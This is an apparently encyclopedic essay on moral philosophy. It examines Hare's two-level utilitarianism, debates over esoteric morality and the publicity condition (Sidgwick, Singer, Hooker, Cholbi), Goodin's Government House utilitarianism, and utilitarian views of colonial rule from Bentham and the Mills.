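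This complaint, too, would remain however honest and kind the elite was. It clearly applies to Sidgwick, who used the phrase himself. Hare's archangel also looks much like an observer with no place in the world. But the father in the picnic example only has to imagine being his children or his friend, who all have ordinary human wants, so Hare could say that critical thinking moves between points of view within human life. Williams would still have objected to the next step, in which the father treats what he finds from each point of view as preferences that differ only in strength.

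## Hare's reply that archangel and prole are roles in every person

Hare had rejected the idea of a moral elite before Williams gave it a name. In his 1978 lecture *Moral Conflicts*, just after introducing the archangel and the prole, he called them "exaggerated versions of the top and bottom classes" in Plato's *Republic*. Philosophers rule Plato's ideal city because they alone know what is good. Soldiers help them, farmers and craftsmen obey, and everyone hears a useful myth about why people belong to different classes. But Hare said it was "far from my intention to divide up the human race into archangels and proles". He said we all share the characteristics of both "to limited and varying degrees and at different ...".

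The two levels are therefore, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "not two social castes, but two roles". Hare thought that people relate to their moral principles much as a club member relates to the club's rules, which he may vote on one evening and simply keep the next day.

The names Hare chose did not help him. "Prole" comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where a ruling Party keeps the proles, the mass of the population, ignorant. Hare had been tempted to call the figure "the intuitionist" instead, after the philosophers who think that moral intuitions need no further support, but feared this might give offence. He explained that intuitionists were not stupid themselves but talked as if the human race were more stupid than it is.

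In the 1976 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Hare allowed that some good people may do no critical thinking at all, and he counted some of his "philosophical colleagues" among them. A professor of ethics could therefore be more of a prole than a tradesman. Much of Hare's impatience was with other philosophers. A reviewer of *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books compared him to a teacher of dim-witted children, with most moral philosophers of the day as the children.

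### One person at both levels

Suppose Ruth, a bus driver, has promised to be at her sister's flat by six to look after the baby. On most days she would set off in time without asking whether promises are worth keeping. Today she comes across an old man, a stranger, who has fallen in an empty street and is bleeding and confused. If she stays to help, she can ring her sister, but her sister will still lose an evening's work.

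Ruth was brought up to keep promises and to help people in trouble, but now she cannot do both. So she has to think critically, like the father with the picnic. She imagines losing an evening's pay because her babysitter did not come. She also imagines lying hurt in the street while a passer-by hurries off to an appointment. She asks which choice she could accept in either position, and decides to stay until an ambulance arrives. This takes her less than a minute and requires no knowledge of moral philosophy.

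An archangel would also know what happens next. Perhaps the man's daughter, a nurse, is about to come round the corner, and Ruth's sister is about to lose her job. In that case Ruth ought to have gone on to the flat. For such cases, Hare borrowed Smart's distinction between the right act, which turns out to be best, and the rational act, which is roughly the one most likely to be right given what the person can know. Ruth's act was rational even if it was not right, and Hare would not have blamed her.

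Hare thought critical thinking suited a "cool hour", which someone who finds an injured man in an empty street hardly has. His lecture includes a harsher case, from the film *The Cruel Sea*. The captain of a small warship can attack a submarine with depth charges, which will kill the shipwrecked men in the water, or he can let it escape to sink more ships. He drops the charges, in anguish. Principles can conflict when there is no time to think the conflict through, and people must then manage as best they can. Hare's considered view was that they supplement their principles with critical thinking "when they have to and when they dare".

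They may have to do so even when no principles conflict, if the case is very unusual. Suppose Ruth promised her father that she would never sell his house, and the sea is now eroding the cliff beneath it. No other duty requires her to sell, but the people who taught her to keep her promises weren't thinking of such cases, so she may reasonably ask whether the principle was meant to cover this one.

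Ruth does the leisurely kind of critical thinking later, when she considers what to teach her children about promises. She could teach them a narrow exception, which lets people break a promise when somebody nearby is in danger, or a broad one, which lets them break it whenever something more important comes up. Suppose that using either exception properly does 10 units of good on average, and using it as an excuse does 5 units of harm. If people use the narrow exception properly 90 times in 100, it does 900 units of good and 50 of harm, so it is worth teaching. If they use the broad one properly only 20 times in 100, it does 200 units of good and 400 of harm, so she should not teach it.

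Hare used the example of seat belts, for which statistics exist. He argued that if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, it is rational to wear one, even though a belt occasionally traps a driver in a burning car. The size of the change in risk matters too, as Hare's general rule allows. Nobody has such figures for promises, so people have to rely on their experience of how others behave, and a bus driver may have as much of that experience as a philosopher.

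How often Ruth should think critically depends on how far she can trust her own powers of thought and character at the time, which each person has to judge for himself. Hare admitted that he had "sidestepped" the question of how often to do so, because he did not regard it as a philosophical one. Someone who overrates his powers may try to think like an archangel and go wrong, like the rebel angels in Milton. Hare recommended Aristotle's advice to lean away from whichever fault tempts one more. Some people apply their principles too rigidly, but he thought that more people, himself included, were too ready to set them aside.

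This leaves the decision with the person who stands to gain the most from a convenient answer. But no official decides that Ruth is fit only to follow rules, as an official would in Williams's colony.

### How the reply meets the charge

Critics who complain that a few people decide the morality everyone else lives by assume that only a few people do critical thinking. Hare addressed his audience in Utah as "legislating members of this kingdom of ends". He adapted the phrase from Kant, who imagined a community in which every rational being makes the moral laws he also obeys. Ruth does this when she decides what to teach her children and then lives by it herself.

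Hare had held something like this view since soon after the war. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he imagines being an interpreter in a Japanese prison camp. He tries to persuade the commander not to send sick men to work on the railway by describing as fully as he can what the commander would be choosing. Then he has to leave the choice to the commander, because "we all have to choose for ourselves". The moral reasoner in this example is a prisoner with no power over anyone.

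Hare also thought that his opponents, not he, depended on an unthinking public. They liked to invent cases such as a sheriff who does the most good by hanging an innocent man and is certain that nobody will find out. Well-brought-up people recoil from this, and Hare thought they should. But he thought these cases turn people against utilitarianism only if something keeps them from reflecting on why they recoil.

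The complaint about concealment is weaker against Hare than against Sidgwick, because Hare's account gives nobody a reason to hide the source of Ruth's principles from her. She is supposed to know it, since she will need it when her principles conflict. Hare also had a reason against secret exceptions that Sidgwick lacked. In the 1976 essay he discusses a man who uses electricity during a power shortage, against the government's instructions, because everyone else is going without. If only pleasure and pain count, as Sidgwick thought, undetected cheating of this kind may harm nobody. For Hare, who counted desires, it does harm even if nobody finds out, because most people very much want not to be cheated. A large enough benefit could still outweigh that harm, so Hare's argument does not rule out secret exceptions altogether.

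Finally, the people who live by the principles can revise them. Hare described a good person as sometimes able and willing to amend what he has been taught. He thought the public sometimes revised its principles badly, and complained that novelists such as D. H. Lawrence had persuaded people to reject traditional principles of marital fidelity by making unusual cases look like everyday ones. This is the same mistake as rejecting seat belts because cars occasionally catch fire, and Hare's remedy was to explain it. He did not propose to keep such novels, or the reasons for fidelity, from anyone.

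Together, these replies answer the complaints about rule by a few and about concealment, if most people do some critical thinking. They do not answer Williams's complaint that Ruth's own mind is then divided between the two roles.

### Writing for the public

Hare wanted people to accept his theory, whereas Sidgwick's utilitarian might have reason to hope that most people would not. Hare once told Lucas that his life was a failure because he had left no disciples. In the 1976 essay he wrote that his "ulterior motive" for studying the meaning of moral words was to help solve practical moral problems "such as trouble most of us". That motive would have made little sense if he had meant the solutions only for other philosophers.

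Hare acted accordingly. His first paper on practical ethics appeared in 1955 in *The Listener*, the BBC's weekly magazine, and he later wrote about apartheid, town planning and medicine and sat on various advisory bodies. He became the first president of the Society for Applied Philosophy, and in 1983 he left Oxford for Florida, mainly to help set up a centre for the subject. The online profile *Richard Hare* records that his former student Peter Singer, speaking at a memorial service in 2002, named pioneering practical ethics as one of Hare's major achievements. *Moral Thinking* is not a popular book, but Munzer (1984), in a long and critical review titled *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, judged it accessible to readers who knew none of Hare's previous work.

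Hare had a theoretical reason to think that many people could learn critical thinking. As Munzer explains, the method uses only ordinary facts and the logic of moral words, so it does not require a special faculty for perceiving moral truths, which some people might have and others lack. Anyone who can use the word "ought" properly already understands the logic, and the rest is finding out the facts and imagining other people's situations.

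Critical thinking is supposed to rely on intuitions about language and never on intuitions about what is right, but Munzer asked how anyone could reliably tell the two apart. If only the keenest philosophers could, Hare's hope that most people will think critically some of the time would be doubtful. Munzer suspected that even the keenest might fail. This is a serious objection to Hare's claim that his method is secure, but it does little to support a moral elite. If philosophers cannot separate the two kinds of intuition either, they are in the same position as Ruth, except that she knows she is relying on her upbringing.

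### What the reply concedes

Hare never claimed that people are equally good at critical thinking. In the 1976 essay he says that how complex everyday principles should be depends on how sophisticated and self-disciplined people are. He adds that one might distinguish "sub-groups within the society" by their ability to handle complex principles. This comes close to Sidgwick's view that it may be right to teach one set of people what it would be wrong to teach another. But Hare's reason is that some people would misapply the complex principles, and he does not suggest hiding those principles from them.

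Hare also thought that the same person may need simpler principles at one stage of life than at another. He expected most people's principles to become more complex with experience, sometimes so complex that they could no longer put them into words. He thought a few people come to appreciate the old simple maxims again.

Hare made a further concession about people who do little critical thinking of their own. He said in his lecture that everyday principles have to come from critical thinking, either our own or that of "people whom we trust to be able to do it". Ruth might take her views on promises from her mother, a priest or a newspaper. Her trust is voluntary and she can withdraw it, but while it lasts somebody else is doing part of her moral thinking. Whether such differences in how much critical thinking people do could produce an elite after all depends on how many people are in her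 position and how few people they trust.

Hare also conceded that nobody is an archangel. He wrote that real societies do not even have philosopher kings to educate them. They depend on people with practical wisdom "of very varying degrees of excellence", who can get things wrong. Even the best of these teachers may pass on principles that their pupils will have good reason to change.

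## The defence of secrecy and its critics

Hare gave nobody a reason to hide utilitarianism from the public, but other utilitarians think Sidgwick was right that such reasons can exist. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, Hare's former student, defended all four of Sidgwick's conclusions in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (*Ratio*, 2010). They argued that every consistent consequentialist has to accept some esoteric morality, except perhaps one who gave openness an overriding value of its own. They knew of nobody who had defended that view.

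### Five tenets and four cases

They listed five main tenets of esoteric morality:

- Some acts are right only if nobody, or almost nobody, finds out about them.
- Some people know better than others what is right in certain circumstances, or can learn it better.
- Different kinds of people need different moral instructions, so there are at least two sets.
- Consequentialists may have to discourage other people from accepting consequentialism.
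- Philosophers who support esoteric morality perhaps ought not to do so openly.

The claims about superior knowledge and separate instructions come closest to describing Williams's elite.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also found an example of secrecy outside utilitarianism, in a Catholic textbook of medical ethics whose advice to doctors works only if patients do not know about it. If a feverish patient asks for his temperature and the truth might alarm him, the textbook says, the doctor may answer that it is normal today, silently adding "for someone in your condition".

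Williams had complained that a theory which nobody needs to believe is hardly worth calling utilitarianism. De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied, following the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a theory can be the best one even if it implies that people should believe another. They also doubted that the world would be better without any consequentialists, citing Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick as utilitarians who had improved it.

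They illustrated each of Sidgwick's conclusions with a case. The first concerns giving to the poor. Suppose that comfortable people ought to give away everything they can spare. If philosophers said so publicly, most people might ignore them, and some might become cynical about ethics altogether. Asking for 10 per cent of income might raise more money. In that case, a consequentialist should advocate 10 per cent in public, give more herself, and privately advise more to the rare person who could manage it.

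In another case, an anti-terrorist officer teaches a hand-picked group how to break prisoners psychologically, while ordering everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. De Lazari-Radek and Singer thought a consequentialist could hardly hold that torture is always wrong, but that without a general ban, soldiers and police would torture far too often. They left open whether anyone could be trained to use such methods only when justified, and thought it enough for their purposes that this was not obviously false. But this case most resembles a Government House, because the trained group has its own code and power over others, and a critic would mainly want to know whether anyone can be trained in this way.

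In a third case, a general must decide what to do with a deserter who has two small children. The penalty is life imprisonment, and only one or two trustworthy people know about the desertion. The general gives the man duties behind the lines and has the records destroyed. If other fathers learned that they could desert without punishment, the army would fight less well, so the general's mercy is right only as long as it stays secret.

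The last case is a familiar objection to consequentialism. A surgeon could kill a patient during a delicate brain operation, without anyone suspecting, and use the patient's organs to save four others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted that the killing would be right if the secret were perfectly safe and the surgeon would never be tempted to do it again in riskier circumstances. But nobody can be sure of either condition. Doctors who thought such killings were sometimes right might become more arrogant, and patients who knew that doctors thought this would be afraid to go to hospital. So it is probably better to say, even in private, that no doctor should ever consider killing a patient who wants to live.

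On this view, people are right to recoil from the surgeon's act because it is good that they do, so their reaction is no reason to reject consequentialism. Hare had said something similar about the sheriff who hangs an innocent man. The argument shows that a consequentialist can explain the reaction, but not that the reaction is mistaken. Someone who thinks the surgeon murdered a patient can accept all of its claims about trust in hospitals.

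Climate change may provide a more ordinary case. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss contributions to climate change that consequentialism does not judge negatively. If one driver's emissions made no difference to the climate, a consequentialist might have reason not to say so publicly, since millions of other drivers could reason the same way.

### Elitism and the reasons for openness

In a later interview, Singer agreed with Williams that it is objectionable for one nation to assume that it has the right to rule others and understands their situation better than they do. But he said that esoteric morality does not inherently involve this attitude. The general, for example, needs to believe only that news of his mercy would encourage desertion. Singer's reply separates esoteric morality from empire and racism, but less clearly from elitism, because one of the five tenets is that some people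 know better than others what is right.

The 2010 paper discusses elites more openly. In it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that consequentialists should usually favour openness, partly because people trust one another more when they share a moral code. Openness also lets people criticise a policy before anyone carries it out. They imagined white colonial administrators discussing how best to govern the natives. The administrators can consult each other and the imperial government, but not the natives, so they tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best.

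De Lazari-Radek and Singer thought it dangerous to divide society into an elite and the masses, even outside a colony. Their examples were nobles and peasants, whites and blacks, Bolsheviks and the masses, and men and women. Members of an elite come to feel superior and easily find reasons for privileges that often harm everyone else. This is a strong objection to letting the officer's hand-picked interrogators judge in secret when to make an exception for themselves.

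Education is another reason for openness. A moral code lasts only if each generation teaches it to the next, and since teaching is public, most of the code must be rules that everyone knows. People who never learn the real reasons for their rules also get no practice in thinking about them. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer didn't think education could be completely open. Adults may tell a small child that "rules are rules" without believing that this is the real reason to obey them.

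Finally, utilitarians who count desires can object to deception much as Hare objects to undetected cheating, since most people presumably do not want doctors or politicians to deceive them.

### Caplan's suspicion about Singer

The case about giving is relevant to Singer's own work, since he argued in a 1972 essay that people should give what they can spare to the global poor. The economist Bryan Caplan later debated him and had the impression that he now asked for only about 10 per cent of income, though Singer was still a utilitarian and had not explained the change. Caplan suspected a "noble lie", Plato's term for a useful myth. When a reader sent him the paper on secrecy, he became almost certain that Singer was feigning moderation for the greater good.

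In *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, recorded in April 2023 for The Joe Walker Podcast, Joe Walker asked Singer whether the 10 per cent standard was an example of esoteric morality. Singer said it was, if the lower standard raised more money, but that he would admit this to anyone who had thought about it and asked why they shouldn't give 20 or 40 per cent. He also said that he had not endorsed the 10 per cent guideline in recent years, which is hard to reconcile with Caplan's account of the debate. Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* has a sliding scale that starts well below 10 per cent and rises to a third of income for the highest earners. He told Walker that very wealthy people ought to give even more.

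Caplan was therefore right that Singer asks the public for less than he thinks people should give, and right about why. But "lie" is too strong, at least for what Singer described to Walker, because recommending a modest standard is different from claiming that morality requires nothing more, and Singer has published the more demanding view. Still, the modest standard works only if most people don't inquire further. Singer said he was relying on Walker not to put this part of the conversation at the start of the programme.

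Walker also asked whether there must be a limit to how many consequentialists a society should have, since people would trust each other less if they knew that everyone practised esoteric morality. Singer thought not, because in a society made up almost entirely of utilitarians, one could trust a stranger to do the most good, though not to keep an appointment if something more important came up. He accepted Walker's suggestion that trust might fall as utilitarians became more common and then rise again.

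When Walker asked for a noble lie that had worked, Singer could not think of one on the spot, but he mentioned the invasion of Iraq as one that had gone badly wrong. As Walker pointed out, successful noble lies may have stayed hidden, so the lack of examples proves little.

### The publicity condition

Some philosophers would rule out esoteric morality from the start because they accept a publicity condition, which requires that a moral theory could be openly taught to everyone it governs. The condition concerns hypothetical publicity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately from actual publicity. A theory might therefore meet the condition even if most people have never heard of it, but not if it works only when they never hear of it.

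John Rawls thought that the publicity condition applied to all ethical principles and followed naturally from seeing them as the terms of a contract. People can hardly agree to terms they are not allowed to know. Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, built publicity into his definition of morality as an informal public system for all rational people. Everyone whose conduct the system judges must know what it forbids, requires and allows. On this definition, a theory that an elite hides from the public could not be the morality by which to judge the public.

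De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that a definition cannot settle a moral question. Whatever the word "morality" means, the general still has to decide what to do with the deserter. They also denied that secrecy lets him favour himself, because he has to ask whether he would accept another general doing the same in relevantly similar circumstances, including secrecy.

This is a good answer to Gert's definition. Rawls's view is harder to dismiss this way because it rests on an idea of what moral principles are for. If they are meant to be terms on which people can live together, it matters whether those people could know them.

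### Hooker's reply

Hooker accepts the publicity condition although he is a consequentialist. On his theory, an act is right if it accords with the moral code whose general acceptance would have the best results. In *Ideal Code, Real World* he condemned Sidgwick's proposal as paternalistic and deceitful, and wrong even if it did the most good. He took the same view even of an imaginary society of one genius and a million people who understand only very simple rules. The genius could do more good by following more complex rules, but Hooker thought he should follow the same rules as everybody else, unless this would lead to disaster.

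De Lazari-Radek and Singer based a counterexample on the exception for disasters, in which the million are soldiers who can defend their country only if each believes he must stay at his post until ordered to retreat. If they were free to judge when a defence was hopeless, they would run at the first sign of danger. The genius serves with one platoon, correctly judges that resistance is useless, and escapes. A television crew then asks him why he left. If he explains that a soldier may leave his post to avoid a disaster, other soldiers will hear it, and the country may fall. He may therefore have to lie, which would be an esoteric morality by Hooker's own rule.

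This shows that Hooker cannot exclude secrecy altogether. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also thought it left little practical difference between his theory and theirs, because he was willing to count one person's death as a disaster. That depends on what else counts as a disaster. Hooker could still reject secrecy when it would do only somewhat more good than openness, and in the deserter's case he would have to decide whether it is a disaster for two children to grow up without their father.

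Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010) replied to their attack. He explained that, under the publicity condition, people must be able to know the rules, which must also be suitable for teaching to children, guiding conduct and people's reactions to it, and justifying one's behaviour to others. He noted that people now associate the condition mostly with Rawls, who had traced it through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant.

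He agreed that secrecy follows from the standard form of act-consequentialism, which judges teaching, blaming and punishing by their results, as it does any other act. The general could then be in the position of Sidgwick's justified rebels. If his mercy became known, a court martial might be right to punish him even if he had acted rightly. He could not defend himself by appealing to any rule that the court ought to announce.

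De Lazari-Radek and Singer conceded that people should generally make decisions by rules and that public morality should consist of rules. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) argued that if nobody should blame a person for following the best of these rules, there are strong reasons to let the same rules determine what is morally wrong.

In an example from the 2010 paper, consequentialists teach a man never to lie because they expect him to misjudge the exceptions. He then tells the truth when a lie would have saved an innocent person's life. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested two ways one might judge him. The first is by the rules meant for him, which would mean having different standards for people who can think critically about morality and people who can't. The second is by a single standard, that each person should do what seems best to them in their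 circumstances. Neither makes him blameworthy. If Hooker is right, he also did nothing wrong, and his teachers have no superior standard that he unknowingly failed to meet.

A consequentialist can reply that the verdict "wrong" has uses besides blame. The man's teachers can learn from it that their rule led to a worse outcome here and that they should look for a better rule. The disagreement is also partly about words. Hooker objected that de Lazari-Radek and Singer treat "morally required" as meaning "what there is decisive reason to do". Someone who would enjoy strawberry sorbet more than toffee sorbet may have a decisive reason to choose strawberry, but has no moral duty to choose it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek's response to critics, *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), took up both the definition of ethics and the role of moral rules.

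The choice of words matters because a person can have a decisive reason that nobody else knows about, but it is much less natural to think that people can be under a moral requirement that nobody may tell them about. Even if Hooker is right about the word "wrong", though, the general can still ask whether he has most reason to spare the deserter.

### Cholbi's argument from burdens

Cholbi also rejects esoteric theories, but he thinks that the usual objections to them fail. He agrees with de Lazari-Radek and Singer that calling such theories incoherent settles the question only by definition. A consequentialist can answer the complaint that they permit deception by saying that deception is usually but not always wrong, and that deceiving people about morality is not a special case. It may seem unfair to judge people by a standard that others hide from them, but nobody has to blame them for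 failing to meet it, and the simpler rules they learn still guide them towards the right acts.

Cholbi's own objection concerns what the elite can know. Living by a moral theory brings benefits and burdens, and anyone who wants to justify the theory has to show that these are reasonable. He argues that nobody can do this without consulting the people who would live with them. How heavy a burden is depends partly on how it feels, and some experiences are hard to judge for people who haven't had them, however much they try to imagine them. His examples include childbirth, becoming a parent and watching a companion die in combat.

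Cholbi thinks we should believe what people say about their own burdens unless we have reason not to. He accepts that they can be wrong. Dickens's Scrooge, for example, finds ordinary moral demands excessive and fails to notice what he demands of his clerk. Since the presumption in favour of believing people is a claim about evidence, a consequentialist cannot dismiss it as somebody else's moral opinion.

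So far, the argument shows only that an elite has to ask people about their burdens, which it could do without revealing its theory. Cholbi tried to close this gap. If people find their burdens unacceptable, any part of the theory might be at fault, such as its account of what is good or its demand that people always do the most good. Cholbi argued that an elite which relies on people's judgement about burdens has little reason to ignore their judgement about everything else, and so should show them the whole theory.

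This step is weak, because researchers testing a drug need patients to report their side effects but need not tell them which drug they are taking. A patient knows best how sick she feels, but that doesn't make her an authority on chemistry. Cholbi grants that people have no similar advantage in judging the rest of a moral theory. The elite might even think the public's judgement reasonable and keep the theory secret because it expects the theory to do harm if it spreads. Patients in a trial, unlike the public under an esoteric morality, have usually agreed not to know. But consent is a moral consideration, and Cholbi wanted his argument to rest on evidence alone.

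Cholbi's argument is more convincing where people can't judge a burden without knowing what it is for. A soldier might accept great danger to save a city but not to spare his commander embarrassment. In the surgeon's case, asking patients whether they accept a small risk that their doctor will kill them for their organs would give the secret away. The case about giving is different, because the secret there relieves most donors of a burden. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to imposing burdens in secret than to keeping one's reasons secret.

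Cholbi also answered Ben Eggleston, who had argued in 2013 that almost every moral theory violates the publicity condition. Most theories require people to prevent disasters, and preventing one might require some people to stop thinking in the theory's terms. Cholbi replied that people who accept a theory can agree to set it aside in an emergency, just as a constitution can let a leader suspend some of its provisions. This reply applies only to people who already accept the theory, so it does not cover a disaster that can be prevented only if some people never learn the theory, as with the genius's fellow soldiers.

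### Whether openness matters only for its effects

In practice the two sides often agree, since de Lazari-Radek and Singer think secrecy usually does more harm than good. They disagree about secret acts that do good and that nobody will ever discover. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think openness matters morally only for its effects, and they treat the desire not to be deceived as one more consideration to weigh. Hooker thinks an act's rightness depends on rules that people could publicly accept, so good results alone cannot justify a secret exception, unless perhaps it prevents a disaster.

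Cholbi rejects secrecy less firmly than he first appears to. He asks for openness because nobody can otherwise know whether people's burdens are justified. Hare's archangel, who has unlimited knowledge, would already know how every burden felt, so Cholbi's argument would give him no reason to explain his theory to anyone. Hooker's rules would still have to be ones that the archangel could teach in public.

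## Utilitarian officials: Goodin's defence and the colonial record

Williams meant "Government House" as a criticism, but the political philosopher Robert Goodin adopted the name for his own theory, while admitting that it had "unfortunate echoes". In *Government house utilitarianism* (1995), a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, he argued that utilitarianism is a much better guide for governments than for private people.

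### Who does the calculating

Philosophers usually classify utilitarian theories by what people should use the utilitarian calculation to choose, such as acts, rules or motives. Goodin classified them by who should use it. He complained that twentieth-century utilitarians had mostly defended their theory in its least plausible form, as a code of personal conduct. Bentham, by contrast, had spent most of his time advising on constitutions, criminal law and public administration.

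Much of what seems wrong in a utilitarian friend seems right in a utilitarian official. Anna's friend would be hurt to learn that she had weighed the costs and benefits before driving out to fetch him. But a minister in charge of disaster relief ought to weigh them. At home he should feed his own children before other people's, but it would be corrupt to put them at the front of the queue for the government's food. Goodin thought officials had a duty to set personal attachments aside as best they could.

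Goodin's main argument concerns what officials know. They usually know what will happen to most people most of the time, but very little about particular individuals. Like Hare, he used the example of seat belts. A government can be confident that a law requiring them will prevent more deaths than it causes, but it cannot know whose deaths it will cause. A law can also make people in general more likely to behave in some way, but it cannot fit each person's circumstances. Officials who want to be utilitarians therefore have to choose general rules by their overall results.

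Goodin also thought general rules desirable in themselves, on utilitarian grounds. People can plan their lives if they can predict what the law will require. If the rules are few and simple, people can also learn and apply them without police supervision, which saves on enforcement costs. Hare had given similar reasons for keeping a parent's moral teaching simple.

A government can also spare individuals some of the theory's harshest demands. Suppose a town of 1,000 households ought to raise £100,000 for famine relief. If only 50 households are willing to give, each must give £2,000, mostly to make up for its neighbours' failure. A tax would cost every household £100. Goodin accepted that the rich might still have to make large sacrifices if the suffering were great enough, and saw no reason why a tragedy should fall on the poor alone.

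### Policies become public

General rules also give officials a reason to respect people's rights. Goodin did not deny that a utilitarian official, like the sheriff Hare discussed, could feel tempted to hang an innocent man. But he thought no government could make this a policy, because people soon work out the policy from what officials have done.

Suppose courts convict half of all thieves and nobody else. A thief then has a 50 per cent risk of prison, and an honest person has none. If the courts also start to imprison one honest person in ten whenever it suits the government, honesty reduces the risk by only 40 percentage points, so people have less reason not to steal. Punishing the innocent therefore does less good the more often officials do it.

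Officials might hope to avoid this by making their exceptions in secret. Goodin answered that it is easier to keep one secret than to hide a practice of keeping secrets. If people discovered that officials secretly broke the rules, they could no longer rely on any rule. Even the first secret exception therefore carries a large expected harm, and each further one may increase the risk of discovery. He did not think this argument was an "ironclad guarantee" against secrecy, since the benefit might occasionally be large enough, and the risk small enough, to justify a secret exception. In a truly exceptional case, he suggested, officials might do best to announce the exception and explain why nobody should expect another.

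Goodin said that rule by principles hidden from the public was not what attracted him to utilitarianism. As a utilitarian he could not promise to reject such rule, but he called it an unwelcome result. His view differs from that of Sidgwick, who thought that even the belief in justified secrecy should probably stay secret.

### Officials and voters

None of these arguments requires officials to answer to anyone. An unelected governor can read accident statistics, pass simple laws and worry about his reputation for keeping to them. Elsewhere in the book, though, Goodin relied on elections. In a review for the Independent Institute, the economist Leland Yeager quoted him as saying that representatives are "ultimately democratically accountable" and would lose office if they did too much against the public's long-term interests. Yeager found this naive and wondered how much Goodin knew of public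 choice theory, the branch of economics that treats politicians and officials as having their own interests.

Elections matter even more because of the kind of welfare Goodin had in mind. People's pleasures and wishes vary too much for a government to track, so he wanted officials to promote basic interests, which are much the same for everyone in a society. These can include things that people do not yet realise would satisfy them. An official who thinks this way can decide, for people's own good, to override what they say they want, so they need some way to stop him if he is wrong about their interests.

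In *Public Service Utilitarianism as a Role Responsibility* (1998), Goodin argued that citizens and voters share the official's duty when they act in their public capacity. This moves his theory closer to Hare's, because utilitarian reasoning is no longer reserved for the government. Colonial subjects had no such public role, so they could not take part in that reasoning.

### The Mills and the East India Company

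Of the leading utilitarians, James Mill and his son John Stuart Mill came closest to being Williams's governor and his officials. James, a Scottish writer and Bentham's disciple, published *The History of British India* in 1817. He had never been to India, and he argued in his preface that this was no great disadvantage. Two years later he took a post in London with the East India Company, a trading company that by then governed much of the country. He rose to head the office that drafted the Company's instructions to its officials in India. John Stuart joined him there in 1823, aged seventeen, and stayed until the British Crown took over the government of India in 1858.

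The younger Mill published *On Liberty* the following year. In it he argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and never merely for his own good. But he excluded children and what he called backward states of society from this principle. He wrote that despotism was "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aimed at their improvement and actually achieved it.

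Scholars disagree about how much this exception permitted. Tunick, in *Tolerant Imperialism*, argues that Mill did not waive the principle of liberty for people he thought uncivilised. On this reading, Mill wanted British rule to protect legal rights, toleration and commerce in India, not to remake Indians by force. That is hard to reconcile with Mill's words about despotism, although Tunick also relies on what Mill did at the Company. According to *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire* (2022), Mill accepted paternal rule over a "less civilized" people to prepare them for democracy, but rejected wars of aggression to establish it. Rejecting such wars would have done little for Indians whom the Company had already conquered.

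Mill saw how hard it was to govern another people well. *John Stuart Mill and the practice of colonial rule in India* (2020) describes him as a much more anxious imperialist than most accounts suggest, and one who set very demanding conditions for British rule. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he pointed out that a government which answers to the people of another country is a despotism. British voters knew little about India, and those most interested in it often hoped to make money there. Mill's remedy was to leave the work to trained administrators whom British politicians could not easily pressure. This protected Indians from the British public but gave them no way to protect themselves from the administrators.

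### Sidgwick on colonies

Sidgwick never worked for a colonial government, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that he served on the Indian Civil Service Board at Cambridge. He discussed colonies in *The Elements of Politics* (1891). David Miller examines that book in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick* and thinks Sidgwick wrote it for politicians, administrators and colonial governors.

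Sidgwick admitted that colonial rule might harm the immediate interests of the people under it. He thought that benefits could outweigh this harm, and listed better public order, improved industry, "a better religion and a truer science". He also counted the pride that educated people in the ruling country took in spreading civilisation. Miller is surprised that Sidgwick gave this pride any weight, and asks why a utilitarian would not persuade people to be proud of something else. Sidgwick was consistent in counting it, since a strict utilitarian has to count every satisfaction. But his calculation shows how easily rulers could count their own feelings as a benefit when judging their own rule.

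He suggested tentatively that colonial rule might need the general consent of the native people, which one could presume from agreements with their chiefs. In his view, it needed no consent if the colonial power had won a war that the "inferior race" had provoked. This exception presumably left the colonial power to judge who had provoked the war.

The historian Bart Schultz has argued that admirers of Sidgwick ignored his views on race for too long. Skelton's review of *Utilitarianism and Empire*, a collection Schultz edited with Georgios Varouxakis, sets out the evidence. Sidgwick used a racial slur in private letters and praised openly racist books by his friends. He also wrote that colonisers must protect the rights of aboriginal peoples, and he did not think civilisation belonged only to white people. Skelton finds the charge of racism fairly persuasive but complains that Schultz does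 not define racism clearly enough.

More important for Williams's argument, Sidgwick defended empire and secrecy in different books, and neither defence depends on the other. He did not mention colonies when he defended esoteric morality in *The Methods of Ethics*, and Goodin calls the enlightened rulers there only "implicitly" colonial. In the passages on colonies that Miller quotes, Sidgwick appeals to the benefits of British rule, not to any need to hide the reasons for it. Williams's picture of a governor with a secret morality therefore combines two views that Sidgwick held but did not himself connect.

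### Bentham against colonies

Bentham had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about empire. In *Emancipate Your Colonies!*, a pamphlet he addressed to the French revolutionaries in 1793, he asked why people who had chosen their own government should not let others choose theirs. He also argued that colonies did not pay.

The political theorist Jennifer Pitts uses Bentham to argue that utilitarianism has no single position on empire. According to Skelton's account of her essay, Bentham had little doubt that non-Europeans could govern themselves, and he thought empires reduced happiness in both the colony and the ruling country. Pitts holds that James and John Stuart Mill turned utilitarianism into an imperialist theory, as part of a wider change in European opinion. Princeton University Press's summary of her book *A Turn to Empire* places Bentham with Adam Smith and Edmund Burke among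 the early critics of empire, and John Stuart Mill with the French liberal Alexis de Tocqueville among its later supporters. Burke and Tocqueville were not utilitarians, so people evidently did not need the theory to take either side.

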